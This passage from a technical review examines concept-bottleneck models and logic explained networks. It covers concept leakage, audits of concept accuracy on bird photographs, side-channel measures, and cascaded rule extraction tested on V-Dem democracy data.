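Nobody has to label concepts by hand, but the scores measure similarity, and a LEN needs values that can count as true or false. If a user standardises each concept separately and applies a sigmoid, an average score becomes 0.5. "Hooked bill" would then count as true for roughly half the photographs, even if only one bird in ten had one. Choosing a threshold that matched the concept's name would require at least some labelled images.

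High class accuracy does not show that the concepts are suitable, since leakage can make even irrelevant ones useful for prediction. Tapli and colleagues therefore test a concept set before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest scores, turn them into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy H. A low value means that a few concepts stand out. The quantity e^H converts this into an effective number of concepts, with a maximum of 100 if all are equally strong:

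| Concept set | Birds (CUB) | Places (Places365) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 74 | 22 |
| Terms from Roman law | 89 | 90 |

For photographs of places, the relevant concepts do clearly better than irrelevant ones. For birds, the human-made attributes do only slightly better than concepts from Roman law. This suggests that SAIL, the vision-language model used in the test, has trouble judging details such as under-tail colour, which rules for bird species need.

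These concepts can also reduce accuracy. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, Tapli and colleagues' bottleneck reached 82.27%, compared with 91.30% for a simple classifier that used the image features directly. Training the bottleneck to imitate that classifier raised its accuracy to 85.47%. On Places365, the bottleneck reached 33.64%, the classifier 47.33%, and the bottleneck trained to imitate it 35.44%. These losses are much larger than the 0.15-point loss in the LEN experiment on birds, where the concept labels encoded the species.

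Another approach finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a large pool of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. A black-box "teacher" then guides the choice of patterns. In each round, the method finds the cases where the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference:

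score of pattern j = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

Here cⱼ lists how active the pattern is in each case, and R contains the remaining differences from the teacher. Suppose the differences in three cases are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. A pattern fully active in the first and third cases scores (0.6 + 0.4)/√2 ≈ 0.71, while one active only in the second scores 0.1. The method adds the first pattern and recomputes the differences.

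The same method works on text if a language encoder replaces the image model. Stammer and colleagues test it on news articles, medical abstracts and six image datasets. They report accuracy close to the teacher's, with fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods. Such patterns could avoid a weakness of LENs that use single words as concepts. An encoder's vector for "good" can depend on whether "not" comes before it, so a pattern could distinguish praise from complaint where a list of words could not.

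A language model can also supply the concepts itself. TBM, a 2023 text bottleneck that Stammer and colleagues cite, repeatedly prompts a large language model to propose new concepts based on texts that the classifier got wrong. If the classifier misjudged several restaurant reviews that complain about slow service, the language model might propose "mentions a long wait". This concept has a readable name from the start, whereas a pattern from an autoencoder has only a number until someone names it.

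A wrong name would not change the classifier's accuracy, but it would make every rule that contains it misleading. Stammer and colleagues suggest that an automatic system propose names by editing inputs, for example changing the colour or shape, and observing whether the pattern responds. They still want a person to check the proposals, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

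## When concept scores carry more than their names say

A concept with a sensible name can mislead if its score depends on something other than the property it names. Suppose a black box g scores photographs of cormorants and shrikes for "hooked bill". Both birds have hooked bills, but most hook-billed birds in g's training photographs were seabirds, so water in the background raises the score. Cormorants get 0.95 and shrikes get 0.55 (invented figures).

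A LEN f can separate the two species using this score c. If it computes σ(10(c − 0.75)) for "cormorant", cormorants get σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and shrikes get σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. But the extraction procedure turns both the cormorants' 0.95 and the shrikes' 0.55 into "true", so the rule becomes "hooked bill ↔ cormorant", which misclassifies every shrike as a cormorant.

This is leakage: the score contains information beyond what the concept's name says. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms using mutual information I, where Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is its score and Y is the class:

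- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). With equal numbers of cormorants and shrikes, the score gives 1 bit about the species and the true concept gives 0 bits.
- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). This would happen if the score for "hooked bill" gave more information about webbed feet than a real hooked bill does.

Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a separate score for each form.

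The leak would be much harder to notice if shrikes scored 0.45 instead of 0.55. The rule "hooked bill ↔ cormorant" would then agree with the network on every photograph and identify every cormorant, so its fidelity and explanation accuracy would both be 100%. But it would wrongly imply that shrikes don't have hooked bills.

### How the extra information gets in

Joint training is the most obvious cause, because it rewards g for any change in a concept score that helps f predict the class. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training and suggested training g without the class labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found that this was not enough to prevent leakage.

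One experiment used a set of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, that contained no 4s or 5s. First, g was trained on just two concepts, "four" and "five", and frozen. Then f was trained to predict parity from g's scores. Neither concept was true of any image, so the correct concept labels would have allowed only a guess, with 50% accuracy, but f reached 69% using the scores.

A concept score for "four" reflects how close an image comes to counting as a four, and this varies among images that are not fours. For example, a 9 might score 0.03 and a 0 might score 0.001. If a LEN used these scores, its rule could not make this distinction. Every image would become "NOT four AND NOT five", and a rule using that conjunction would be right half the time.

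Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete, meaning the concepts lack some of the information needed to predict the class. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, x, y and z, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive. One jointly trained bottleneck had concepts only for the signs of x and y.

If x and y have the same sign, the class is certain. If their signs differ, the class depends on z. A classifier given only the true labels for x and y can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that carried only its own concept would have given 0.5. Joint training had evidently encoded z, the missing concept,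 in the other two scores.

Adding an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably represent z. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues removed the correlations between concept representations, but uncorrelated representations could still share information.

In some designs the concepts barely matter. Tapli and colleagues point out that several recent bottlenecks compute the concept scores as W₁h, where h is the image's feature vector, and the class scores as W₂W₁h. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so with enough concepts the model is just a linear classifier on the image features. Such bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even with random strings like "yeoxs" as concepts. To remedy this, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the network that computes the scores. The non-linear layers of a LEN would probably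 not help, since they come after the scores, which would still contain most of the image features.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a score. Their four bottlenecks for the CUB bird photographs predicted concepts with 95–97% accuracy. But under every training scheme, the pixels marked as relevant were spread over most of the bird, as Margeloiu and colleagues had found. For one wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked much the same.

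Saliency maps are only approximations. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* because they also altered the networks and the photographs.

The usual class-level labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network that followed the visible evidence would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the class-level labels. Bottlenecks often reach 95%, which suggests that they recognise the species and predict its typical attributes, including ones the photograph doesn't show.

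Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the species from the annotators' labels for each photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing and more than 70% for common bottlenecks. Scores for the named concepts could support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because only one person labelled each photograph and an image can contain finer evidence than a yes-or-no label. But the gap is too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

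To find the source of the extra accuracy, they limited how much of the photograph could influence each concept score. They then froze the scores and fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from them:

| Image area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
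| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the drop in species accuracy comes with the first restriction, even though it reduces concept accuracy by only five points. This suggests that the unrestricted scores contained a lot of information about the species from elsewhere in the image. But small patches also make it harder to recognise shapes and patterns, and changing the image network may have had other effects, so not all of the 29-point drop is due to leakage.

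Joint training had the opposite effect. With 33-pixel patches, it made the scores more accurate at identifying species (55%, up from 43%) but less accurate at measuring the concepts they were named after (71%, down from 90%).

Even small patches did not ensure that g used the right part of the image. When trained on class-level labels, the network mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the head, the scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced this reliance on the head.

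### What true-or-false concepts cost

An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, so that f cannot use the difference between 0.55 and 0.95. Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect by fitting one probe to the graded scores and another to the rounded ones. They tested a standard jointly trained bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by an internal vector as well as a score:

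| Model | Concept labels | Own predictions | Graded scores | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Standard bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With labels for each photograph, rounding the concept scores lowered performance by 5 points for the standard bottleneck and 13 for the embedding model. With class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, but much information may still have leaked. A network that recognises the species from the animal's head can give every attribute in the species' code a score near 0 or 1, and rounding those scores leaves the leaked information intact.

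The standard bottleneck trained on individual photographs is further evidence that rounding concept scores does not stop them from carrying extra information. Its rounded scores were enough to identify 52.1% of the birds, while the annotators' labels for the same concepts were enough to identify at most 37.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that even a modest number of meaningless true-or-false concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data.

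### Accuracy against correct concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, examined whether the concepts that a bottleneck uses for a photograph are actually present. They define precision as the share of these active concepts that the annotators marked as present. They compared concept predictors trained on human labels with CLIP, a vision-language model that received only the concepts' names. The data were CUB and SUN, a set of photographs of scenes. The table shows two of their methods for choosing the active concepts:

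| Source of the scores | Selection method | CUB accuracy | CUB precision | SUN accuracy | SUN precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 0.153 | 65.1% | 0.104 |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 80.0% | 0.339 | 59.7% | 0.270 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.182 | 62.0% | 0.131 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.538 | 56.4% | 0.345 |

The most accurate model for birds used about 51 of the 312 concepts per photograph, and only about 8 of those were correct, a precision of 0.153. This is not much better than random selection, which would have a precision of about 0.09, given that the two birds Panousis and Marcos show in detail have 28 and 30 annotated attributes.

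The model with the highest precision on CUB was 5.7 points less accurate, but the drop can't be attributed to correct concepts alone, because the model also used a different selection method. With the Bernoulli method, the trained predictor was almost three times as precise as CLIP on CUB and slightly more accurate, but on SUN it was 5.6 points less accurate than CLIP. The accuracy lost by using correct concepts therefore depends on the data and the method.

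Panousis and Marcos define Clarity as the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision and sparsity (the share of concepts left unused). The most accurate CUB model has a Clarity of 0.33, and the most precise has 0.72. They also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts alone whether a model had classified an image correctly. Average trust in each model correlated with Clarity (r = 0.97) and precision (r = 0.94), but tended to be lower for the more accurate models. People may thus distrust a model that is usually right, because the concepts it displays are wrong.

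In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) give another example of the drawback of a bottleneck. They classified 484 photographs of sheep as showing no pain, moderate pain or severe pain. Always predicting "no pain" would be right for 69% of the photographs, so they report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and would be 0 for that strategy. The bottleneck predicts pain from eight facial signs that veterinary assessors use, such as "ear rotated".

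| Model | κ | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.609 ± 0.046 | None |
| Residual-attention model | 0.578 ± 0.084 | Attention to clinical phrases |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | Contributions of eight facial signs |

The bottleneck scores 0.085 lower than the encoder. The standard deviations across the five test groups overlap, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that any single difference is significant. The residual-attention model's advantage over the bottleneck is also less useful than it looks, because its explanations had almost no bearing on its predictions. Removing a whole clinical phrase changed the predicted class's score by only about 0.0001.

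When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained the bottleneck without concept labels, κ stayed about the same (0.528), but concept accuracy fell from 80% to 11%. The model still predicted pain from eight scores with clinical names, but the names no longer described what the scores measured, and no one could have detected this from the pain predictions alone.

The version trained with concept labels also had a misnamed concept. An "extended V" nose is a sign of severe pain and occurs only once in the data. In twelve test images, the bottleneck assigned it to six of eleven noses. Annotators had labeled all six relaxed, and the model used the concept as evidence *against* pain. The model had apparently learned some other feature common in pain-free sheep. A rule extracted from such scores could link an extended-V nose to the absence of pain, which would describe the model correctly but reverse the sign's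 clinical meaning.

Sharing information between parts of the face raised κ from 0.446 to 0.524 but reduced concept accuracy from 91% to 80%, because the score for an ear then depended partly on the eyes and nose.

### Side channels

A side channel gives the final classifier extra information from the image that isn't tied to any named concept. This can recover the accuracy lost to an incomplete concept set, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

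Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They write its prediction from concepts c and side-channel information z as

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z), summed over c and z

Replacing p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image disables the side channel. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases where the predicted class stays the same. If disabling the side channel changes the prediction for 300 of 1,000 photographs, for example, the score is 70%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin of error with 1,000 cases is about ±4.3 points. (The paper's own example gives ±2, which is too narrow.)

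Debot and Marra report that existing models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. They therefore added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel, which made the models easier to interpret and correct. However, a stronger penalty also lets the model use less of the information that the side channel was meant to supply.

A model may need a side channel even if its concepts fully determine the class. For example, if the class is the XOR of two concepts, a linear classifier cannot compute it from the concepts alone. A LEN can represent XOR, so in principle it would need a side channel only for information the concepts lack.

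Readable rules do not remove the problem. The Concept Memory Reasoner, a model that Debot and Marra discuss, learns a set of logic rules and uses a side channel to choose which one to apply. A doctor could read the rule applied to a patient but would not know why the model chose it.

The score also can't detect leakage in the concepts themselves. Suppose a bottleneck recognises cormorants by a "hooked bill" score that depends on water. It has no side channel, so its predictions would count as fully independent of a side channel. Debot and Marra explicitly assume that the user has taken separate measures against leakage.

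### Learning from an opaque teacher

Another way to recover accuracy is to train the bottleneck to imitate a more accurate black box, called the teacher. This resembles the copying loss used to explain a black box, but here the bottleneck makes the final predictions and the teacher is needed only during training.

In Tapli and colleagues' version, the final classifier's loss combines the error on the true labels, a penalty on large weights and the difference from the teacher's outputs. The teacher is a linear classifier on the image features, and imitating it narrows the accuracy gap between the two classifiers.

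The concept network is trained first, so the teacher cannot change the concept scores. But training the classifier to match the teacher can still lead it to use any leaked information in those scores that improves the match. An increase in accuracy therefore does not show that the named concepts explain more of the predictions.

In Stammer and colleagues' method, the teacher also influences which concepts enter the bottleneck. Each round finds image regions that are important for the teacher's predictions but not for the current bottleneck's, and considers only the patterns active there. If the teacher uses water to classify cormorants, the method will tend to select a pattern for water. A rule containing "water" would expose this shortcut, but the rule would hide it if the pattern were given a name like "seabird plumage".

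Stammer and colleagues note that even a well-named concept can reflect a spurious correlation. They also train the classifier to work with only the first few concepts selected, so it can stop early on easy images and leave the reader fewer concepts to check.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so the image contains information about the class that the concepts lack: I(Y; X | C) > 0. A bottleneck that excludes all of this information cannot be as accurate as one that uses it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

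- **Sufficiency:** the representation includes the information about the class that the concepts lack.
- **Localization:** the information about each concept stays in a known component, which a person can change without destroying the rest.

One approach adds a loss for class errors made after every concept has been set to its true value. The classifier then has to use the corrected concepts together with the extra information.

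He tested this on CUB with two bottlenecks and only 22 concepts. One bottleneck had no side channel and used independent training, which limits leakage. The other had 500 extra unlabelled units and the new loss.

| Measure | Independent bottleneck | With 500 extra units and the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The second model also responded well to interventions. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent bottleneck, compared with 4.45 between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the supposedly interpretable one, and that critics who call it less interpretable should say what they mean by "interpretable".

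This is good evidence that leakage does not have to prevent interventions, but weaker evidence about explanations, because the five largest weights may belong to named concepts while the 500 unnamed units have a large combined effect. The leaky model also correctly identified at least 49% of the photographs that the independent bottleneck got wrong, and the 22 named concepts are unlikely to explain most of those successes.

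Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that the realistic alternative is a much less accurate model. He accepts that leakage may also encourage shortcuts that fail on new kinds of data, but considers this a general problem with neural networks. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but insist that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

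Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is persuasive if the main goal is an accurate classifier that accepts corrections. It fits a LEN less well, because the double arrow ("exactly when") in a LEN's rule means that the named concepts completely determine the class. The double arrow is no longer justified if unnamed information also affects the prediction.

### Consequences for a LEN's rules

None of the measurements above come from a LEN, so applying them to a LEN's rules is an inference. But the LEN experiment on birds used class-level labels and an ordinary image network that was not restricted to local patches. Saralajew and colleagues found that, under these conditions, scores for body parts other than the head can depend on the head or on the whole bird.

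The rule for the Laysan albatross, for example, requires that the bird not have a white under-tail. The rule may correctly describe how f uses g's scores. But if g computes the "white under-tail" score mainly from the head, the rule is misleading about the image, and a photograph with the under-tail hidden could get the same score.

The parsimony criterion might make this worse. A score that contains leaked information about the species can be more useful to f than one that measures only the named property. A LEN limited to a few concepts may therefore select the leaky ones.

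Fidelity would not reveal the problem, because the rule and the network both depend on g's scores. Nor would explanation accuracy, if the rule is tested on those scores. It would be more informative to test the rule on the annotators' labels for individual photographs. Suppose the rule finds 90% of the albatrosses from g's scores but only 50% from the labels. Labelling mistakes could explain some of the gap, so the next step would be to blur the under-tail in the photographs and see whether the under-tail score changes.

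## Cascading: several explanation networks in sequence

The cascading pipeline consists only of LENs, unlike the concept-bottleneck pipeline, which includes a black box, so the user can extract rules at every stage. Each LEN takes the previous one's output concepts as its input.

### The wiring

Ciravegna and colleagues write the input and output spaces of s LENs as (C₁, E₁), (C₂, E₂), …, (Cₛ, Eₛ), with Cⱼ = Eⱼ₋₁ for j > 1. Three LENs in sequence therefore compute f₃(f₂(f₁(c))).

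The first LEN needs input features that are already concepts, as in the end-to-end pipeline. It therefore can't take a photograph directly, and putting an image network in front would turn the cascade into a concept-bottleneck pipeline with extra levels.

Every level of a cascade also needs names for its concepts and, in the supervised version that Ciravegna and colleagues tested, labels. Suppose a hospital wants one LEN to predict conditions such as kidney failure from patient records, and a second LEN to predict death from those conditions. To train the first LEN, someone has to record which training patients had each condition, whereas a single LEN that predicted death directly from the records would need only the outcomes.

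In return, the doctor gets an explanation in two stages. The upper rule might be "kidney failure AND high age ↔ death". If she doubts that the patient has kidney failure, she can look up the lower rule for that condition and compare it with the chart.

Leakage can still occur without a black box, because f₂ can use differences in f₁'s graded scores that the rules ignore. But the user can investigate these differences more easily than in a concept bottleneck, because all of f₁'s inputs have names.

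### Combining the rules

To express the final class in terms of the original inputs, the user replaces each intermediate concept with its own rule. Ciravegna and colleagues' example comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a database about political systems. Their μ network's rule, with the variable codes written out, is

free expression AND free association AND clean elections AND elected officials AND equality before the law ↔ electoral democracy

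The following lower rules are invented:

- free expression ↔ NOT censorship AND NOT media bias
- free association ↔ NOT party ban AND independent opposition
- clean elections ↔ independent election authority AND NOT vote buying
- elected officials ↔ elected legislature AND elected head of government
- equality before the law ↔ independent high court AND NOT political imprisonment

Substitution produces a single AND with ten terms, which is still just about readable. It starts with "NOT censorship AND NOT media bias AND NOT party ban".

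The length grows much faster when the lower rules contain OR. Suppose the rule for clean elections is "(independent election authority AND NOT vote buying) OR (foreign observers AND NOT voter intimidation)". If all five lower rules have this form, the combined rule, written as an OR of ANDs, has one AND for each way of choosing one alternative from every lower rule. There are 2⁵ = 32 such ANDs with ten terms each, so the rule has 320 terms. In general, an AND of m concepts, each with a rule of n ANDs containing t terms, expands to m·t·nᵐ terms before simplification.

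The same rules have only 5 + 5 × 4 = 25 terms if they are left in layers, because "clean elections" is defined once instead of being repeated in all 32 ANDs. The preprint's measure of complexity doesn't reflect this advantage, since it counts terms after expansion.

Negating an intermediate concept can also lengthen the explanation. Negating a single AND splits it into alternatives but keeps the number of terms, as when "NOT (censorship-free AND unbiased)" becomes "NOT censorship-free OR NOT unbiased". But if a rule joins n ANDs of t terms each with OR, its negation has tⁿ ANDs of n terms each. Three ANDs of four terms (12 terms) become 64 ANDs of three terms (192 terms).

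Negation can also make a combined rule shorter. Under the μ network's rule, a country is *not* an electoral democracy if at least one of the five concepts is false. If each lower rule consists of two ANDs of two terms, joined by OR, each negated concept expands to eight terms, and joining all five with OR gives 40. The rule for democracies, which classifies countries identically, needs 320 terms.

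Negation creates a less visible problem. A lower rule is false by default for an unfamiliar combination of indicators, which makes "NOT free expression" true. The combined rule would then classify a country as undemocratic merely because the data contain no country like it.

### How disagreements add up

Each extracted rule can disagree with its own network, and a combined rule inherits disagreements from every level. On V-Dem, the μ network's upper rules agree with the network in 94.7% of cases. Suppose that each of the five lower rules has a fidelity of 95%, which is an assumption, since neither LEN paper reports this figure. If the disagreements are independent, all six rules agree with their networks in

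0.95⁵ × 0.947 ≈ 73%

of cases. Depending on how the disagreements overlap, the true share could be anywhere from 69.7%, if no two ever fall on the same case, to 94.7%, if they overlap as much as possible. Considerable overlap is likely, because a country near the threshold for one concept is often near the threshold for others too.

The combined rule can still give the same final answer as the networks when one of the lower rules is wrong. An AND is false as soon as one of its parts is false, so a mistake about free expression doesn't matter in a country without clean elections. Here is how often the five lower rules would lead to the same answer as the network's own intermediate concepts, if each rule is wrong 5% of the time in either direction:

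| Concepts that are true according to the network | Answer | Same answer from the lower rules |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Democracy | 77.4% |
| Four | Not a democracy | 95.9% |
| Three | Not a democracy | 99.8% |

If 40% of cases fall in the top row and the rest in the second, the lower rules give the same answer in about 88% of cases. The upper rule's own disagreements reduce this to about 84%, still well above 73%.

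The remaining contradictions are mostly in one direction. In this example, about four-fifths of the wrong answers from the lower rules classify a democracy as a non-democracy. A combined rule with a long AND at the top will generally miss members of the class much more often than it includes non-members, and this difference would not be visible in an average fidelity.

### The democracy experiment

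V-Dem covers 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. It contains 483 low-level indicators such as media bias and party bans, 82 mid-level indices such as freedom of association, and five high-level indices of democratic principles. In the cascade, f₁ maps the indicators to the mid-level indices, and f₂ uses those to predict whether the country is an electoral democracy. Each case therefore has 483 + 82 + 2 = 567 labels. (The index ranges printed in the preprint are slightly off and would put one of the two class labels among the mid-level indices as well. The counts in the same passage suggest that this is a misprint.)

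The table adds the entropy-based network of Barbiero and colleagues, who used the same data:

| Method | Model accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Fidelity | Terms in the rule | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | 94.51% | 89.88% | 90.90% | 3.1 | 46% |
| ReLU network | 92.08% | 90.21% | 96.36% | 18.4 | 65% |
| Bayesian rule list | 91.23% | 91.21% | 100% | 145.7 | 73% |
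| μ network | 90.40% | 88.18% | 94.73% | 9.1 | 42% |
| ψ network | 89.78% | 67.08% | 69.67% | 5.4 | 38% |
| Decision tree | 85.61% | 85.45% | 100% | 30.2 | 72% |

All the LENs predicted better than the decision tree. The Bayesian rule lists had the most accurate rules, but the average list had 146 terms. The rule list that Ciravegna and colleagues print is identical to the μ network's five-term rule, but they chose it as one of the best examples. The five-term rule also deserves little weight because the μ network had low consistency, and other runs often relied on different indices.

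Both papers list rules only for the upper step, and Barbiero and colleagues state that their explanations are for f₂. A full set for the lower step would contain 82 rules over the 483 indicators. Neither paper reports how accurate, long or faithful such rules would be, or tests a rule that combines the two steps. The table is therefore evidence about one LEN with 82 inputs, and does not test the claim that rules at several levels of a cascade work together.

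f₁ may even have had no influence on these scores. Barbiero and colleagues print part of a V-Dem decision tree, and that part tests five indices, each against a threshold of exactly 0.5. As with the tree for the intensive-care data, this almost certainly means that the inputs were zeros and ones. These could be f₁'s rounded predictions or the true mid-level labels. If f₂ received the true labels, the experiment measured an ordinary end-to-end LEN, and the results don't include the mistakes that f₁ would pass on.

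Barbiero and colleagues report 94.53% accuracy for an ordinary neural network and 94.51% for their own. If the ordinary network went directly from the 483 indicators to the class, this result would suggest that the middle layer doesn't reduce accuracy. The paper's main text supports this reading by describing the baseline as working directly on the input data. But a footnote describes it as the entropy-based network with an ordinary first layer, which suggests that it replaced f₂ and received the same 82 indices. In that case, the comparison tests only the entropy-based layer.

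The paper doesn't settle the question, and neither does the 93.08% that a random forest reached on the concepts. The margins of error are also wide enough that either network could truly be about 2.5 points better than the other.

A country's political system usually changes little from one year to the next. If France in 1995 is in the training data and France in 1996 is in the test data, a classifier can get the test example right because it is nearly identical to the training example. Both papers used cross-validation, but neither mentions keeping all of a country's years in the same group. The accuracies may therefore overstate how well the networks would classify a country that was not in the training data.

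### A class defined by its concepts

V-Dem's electoral democracy index is computed from five mid-level indices: freedom of expression, freedom of association, clean elections, elected officials and suffrage. The formula gives equal weight to the weighted average of the five and to their product. Ciravegna and colleagues took the class label from V-Dem's high-level indices, presumably by applying a cut-off to the electoral democracy index.

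The μ network's rule contains four of the five ingredients in V-Dem's own definition, with equality before the law in place of suffrage. The rule therefore mostly recovers that definition, which is a sensible result but not evidence about what makes countries democratic.

Another input, v2x_mpi, is even closer to the label. It appears in a rule list that Barbiero and colleagues print for the other class, non-electoral democracies. The name is short for "multiplicative polyarchy index", where "polyarchy" is a political science term for electoral democracy. This index is the product in the second half of the formula, so a classifier with access to it already has a large part of the label.

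A label that is a formula over the inputs should be easy to predict almost perfectly from the exact indices. The two best networks both stopped near 94.5%, which is another sign that they received true-or-false values instead. Suppose all five ingredients are 0.6 in one country and 0.9 in another. The first country's index is ½(0.6 + 0.6⁵) ≈ 0.34 and the second's is ½(0.9 + 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.75. If the cut-off is 0.5 for both the ingredients and the index, only the second country is an electoral democracy, but all five concepts are true for both countries, so no rule over those concepts could distinguish them.

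V-Dem also computes many of its mid-level indices from low-level indicators, so the lower LEN would mostly recover formulas too. The database is convenient for a demonstration because the hierarchy and its labels already exist. It could also have provided a stricter test, since researchers could have compared each extracted rule with the known formula. Most other fields have neither a ready-made hierarchy nor a formula to check against.

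### The ψ network as a cascade without names

The ψ network keeps only a few connections into each neuron and yields a rule for every neuron. It resembles a cascade inside a single network, and Ciravegna and colleagues also describe it this way, treating each layer as another LEN.

Unlike the intermediate concepts in a cascade, the hidden neurons have no names or labels. Training adjusts the whole network at once to predict the final class, so a hidden neuron can represent any combination that helps predict that class. Its rule might be "party ban AND NOT elected legislature", which a reader can understand but cannot check against a recorded value. A political scientist could correct "free association" in a cascade, but would have no basis for correcting an unnamed hidden neuron.

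The only measurements of rules combined across layers in the two LEN papers come from the ψ network, and the results are poor. On V-Dem, its combined rules agreed with its predictions in 69.7% of cases. Barbiero and colleagues report that the network had two hidden layers, with ten and five neurons, and that each neuron kept at most three connections. The output therefore depends on up to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 neurons. If each neuron's rule matched the neuron 97% of the time, and disagreements were independent, all 13 would match in 67% of cases.

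A cascade should do better than a ψ network because labels push its intermediate scores towards 0 and 1, so thresholding them loses less information. A hidden neuron in a ψ network may often have a score near 0.5. A cascade can also threshold at fewer points. This argument still needs to be tested by extracting the lower rules, combining them and measuring the result.

### Corrections at several levels

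Ciravegna and colleagues expect a cascade to support human intervention at different levels of abstraction. If an expert finds that V-Dem wrongly records a party ban, she can correct the record, after which f₁ recomputes the mid-level indices and f₂ recomputes the class. If she disagrees with the index for free association itself, she can change that instead, and only f₂ has to run again.

Corrections at different levels can interfere with each other. If a user sets the free association index to true and then corrects an indicator, f₁ will recompute the index and may undo the first correction. The system therefore has to hold corrected concepts fixed. Because information flows only upwards, changing the index leaves the indicators as they were. The index may then be true while its lower-level rule evaluates to false, and someone reading both levels would find that the explanation contradicts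 itself.

The preprint does not test any of this. Concept-bottleneck researchers have since built models with layers or networks of concepts and tested such corrections, but these models generally do not extract the kind of rules that a LEN does.

### Concepts connected by causes

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) arranges the concepts in a causal graph. De Felice and colleagues object that an ordinary bottleneck connects every concept directly to the class. If a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a reader might wrongly conclude that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer. In a causal graph, the arrow would run from cancer to cough.

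A LEN cascade has more structure than a flat bottleneck, but its arrows don't represent causes either. A party ban is part of what "absence of free association" means, more than a cause of it. A LEN that predicts a disease from its symptoms runs from effect to cause.

Their model works as follows. A network first turns the raw input into one internal vector Uᵢ for each concept. The model predicts the concepts at the start of the graph from these vectors. For every later concept i, it computes

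Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼVⱼ

where the sum runs over the concepts j with an arrow into i. A further network computes the weights θᵢⱼ from Uᵢ, so they can differ from one case to the next. If "bronchitis" has a weight of 0.6 and "smoker" a weight of 0.1 for a particular patient, for example, the doctor can read off how much each one contributed to the prediction of breathlessness. She can't read off why the weights have those values.

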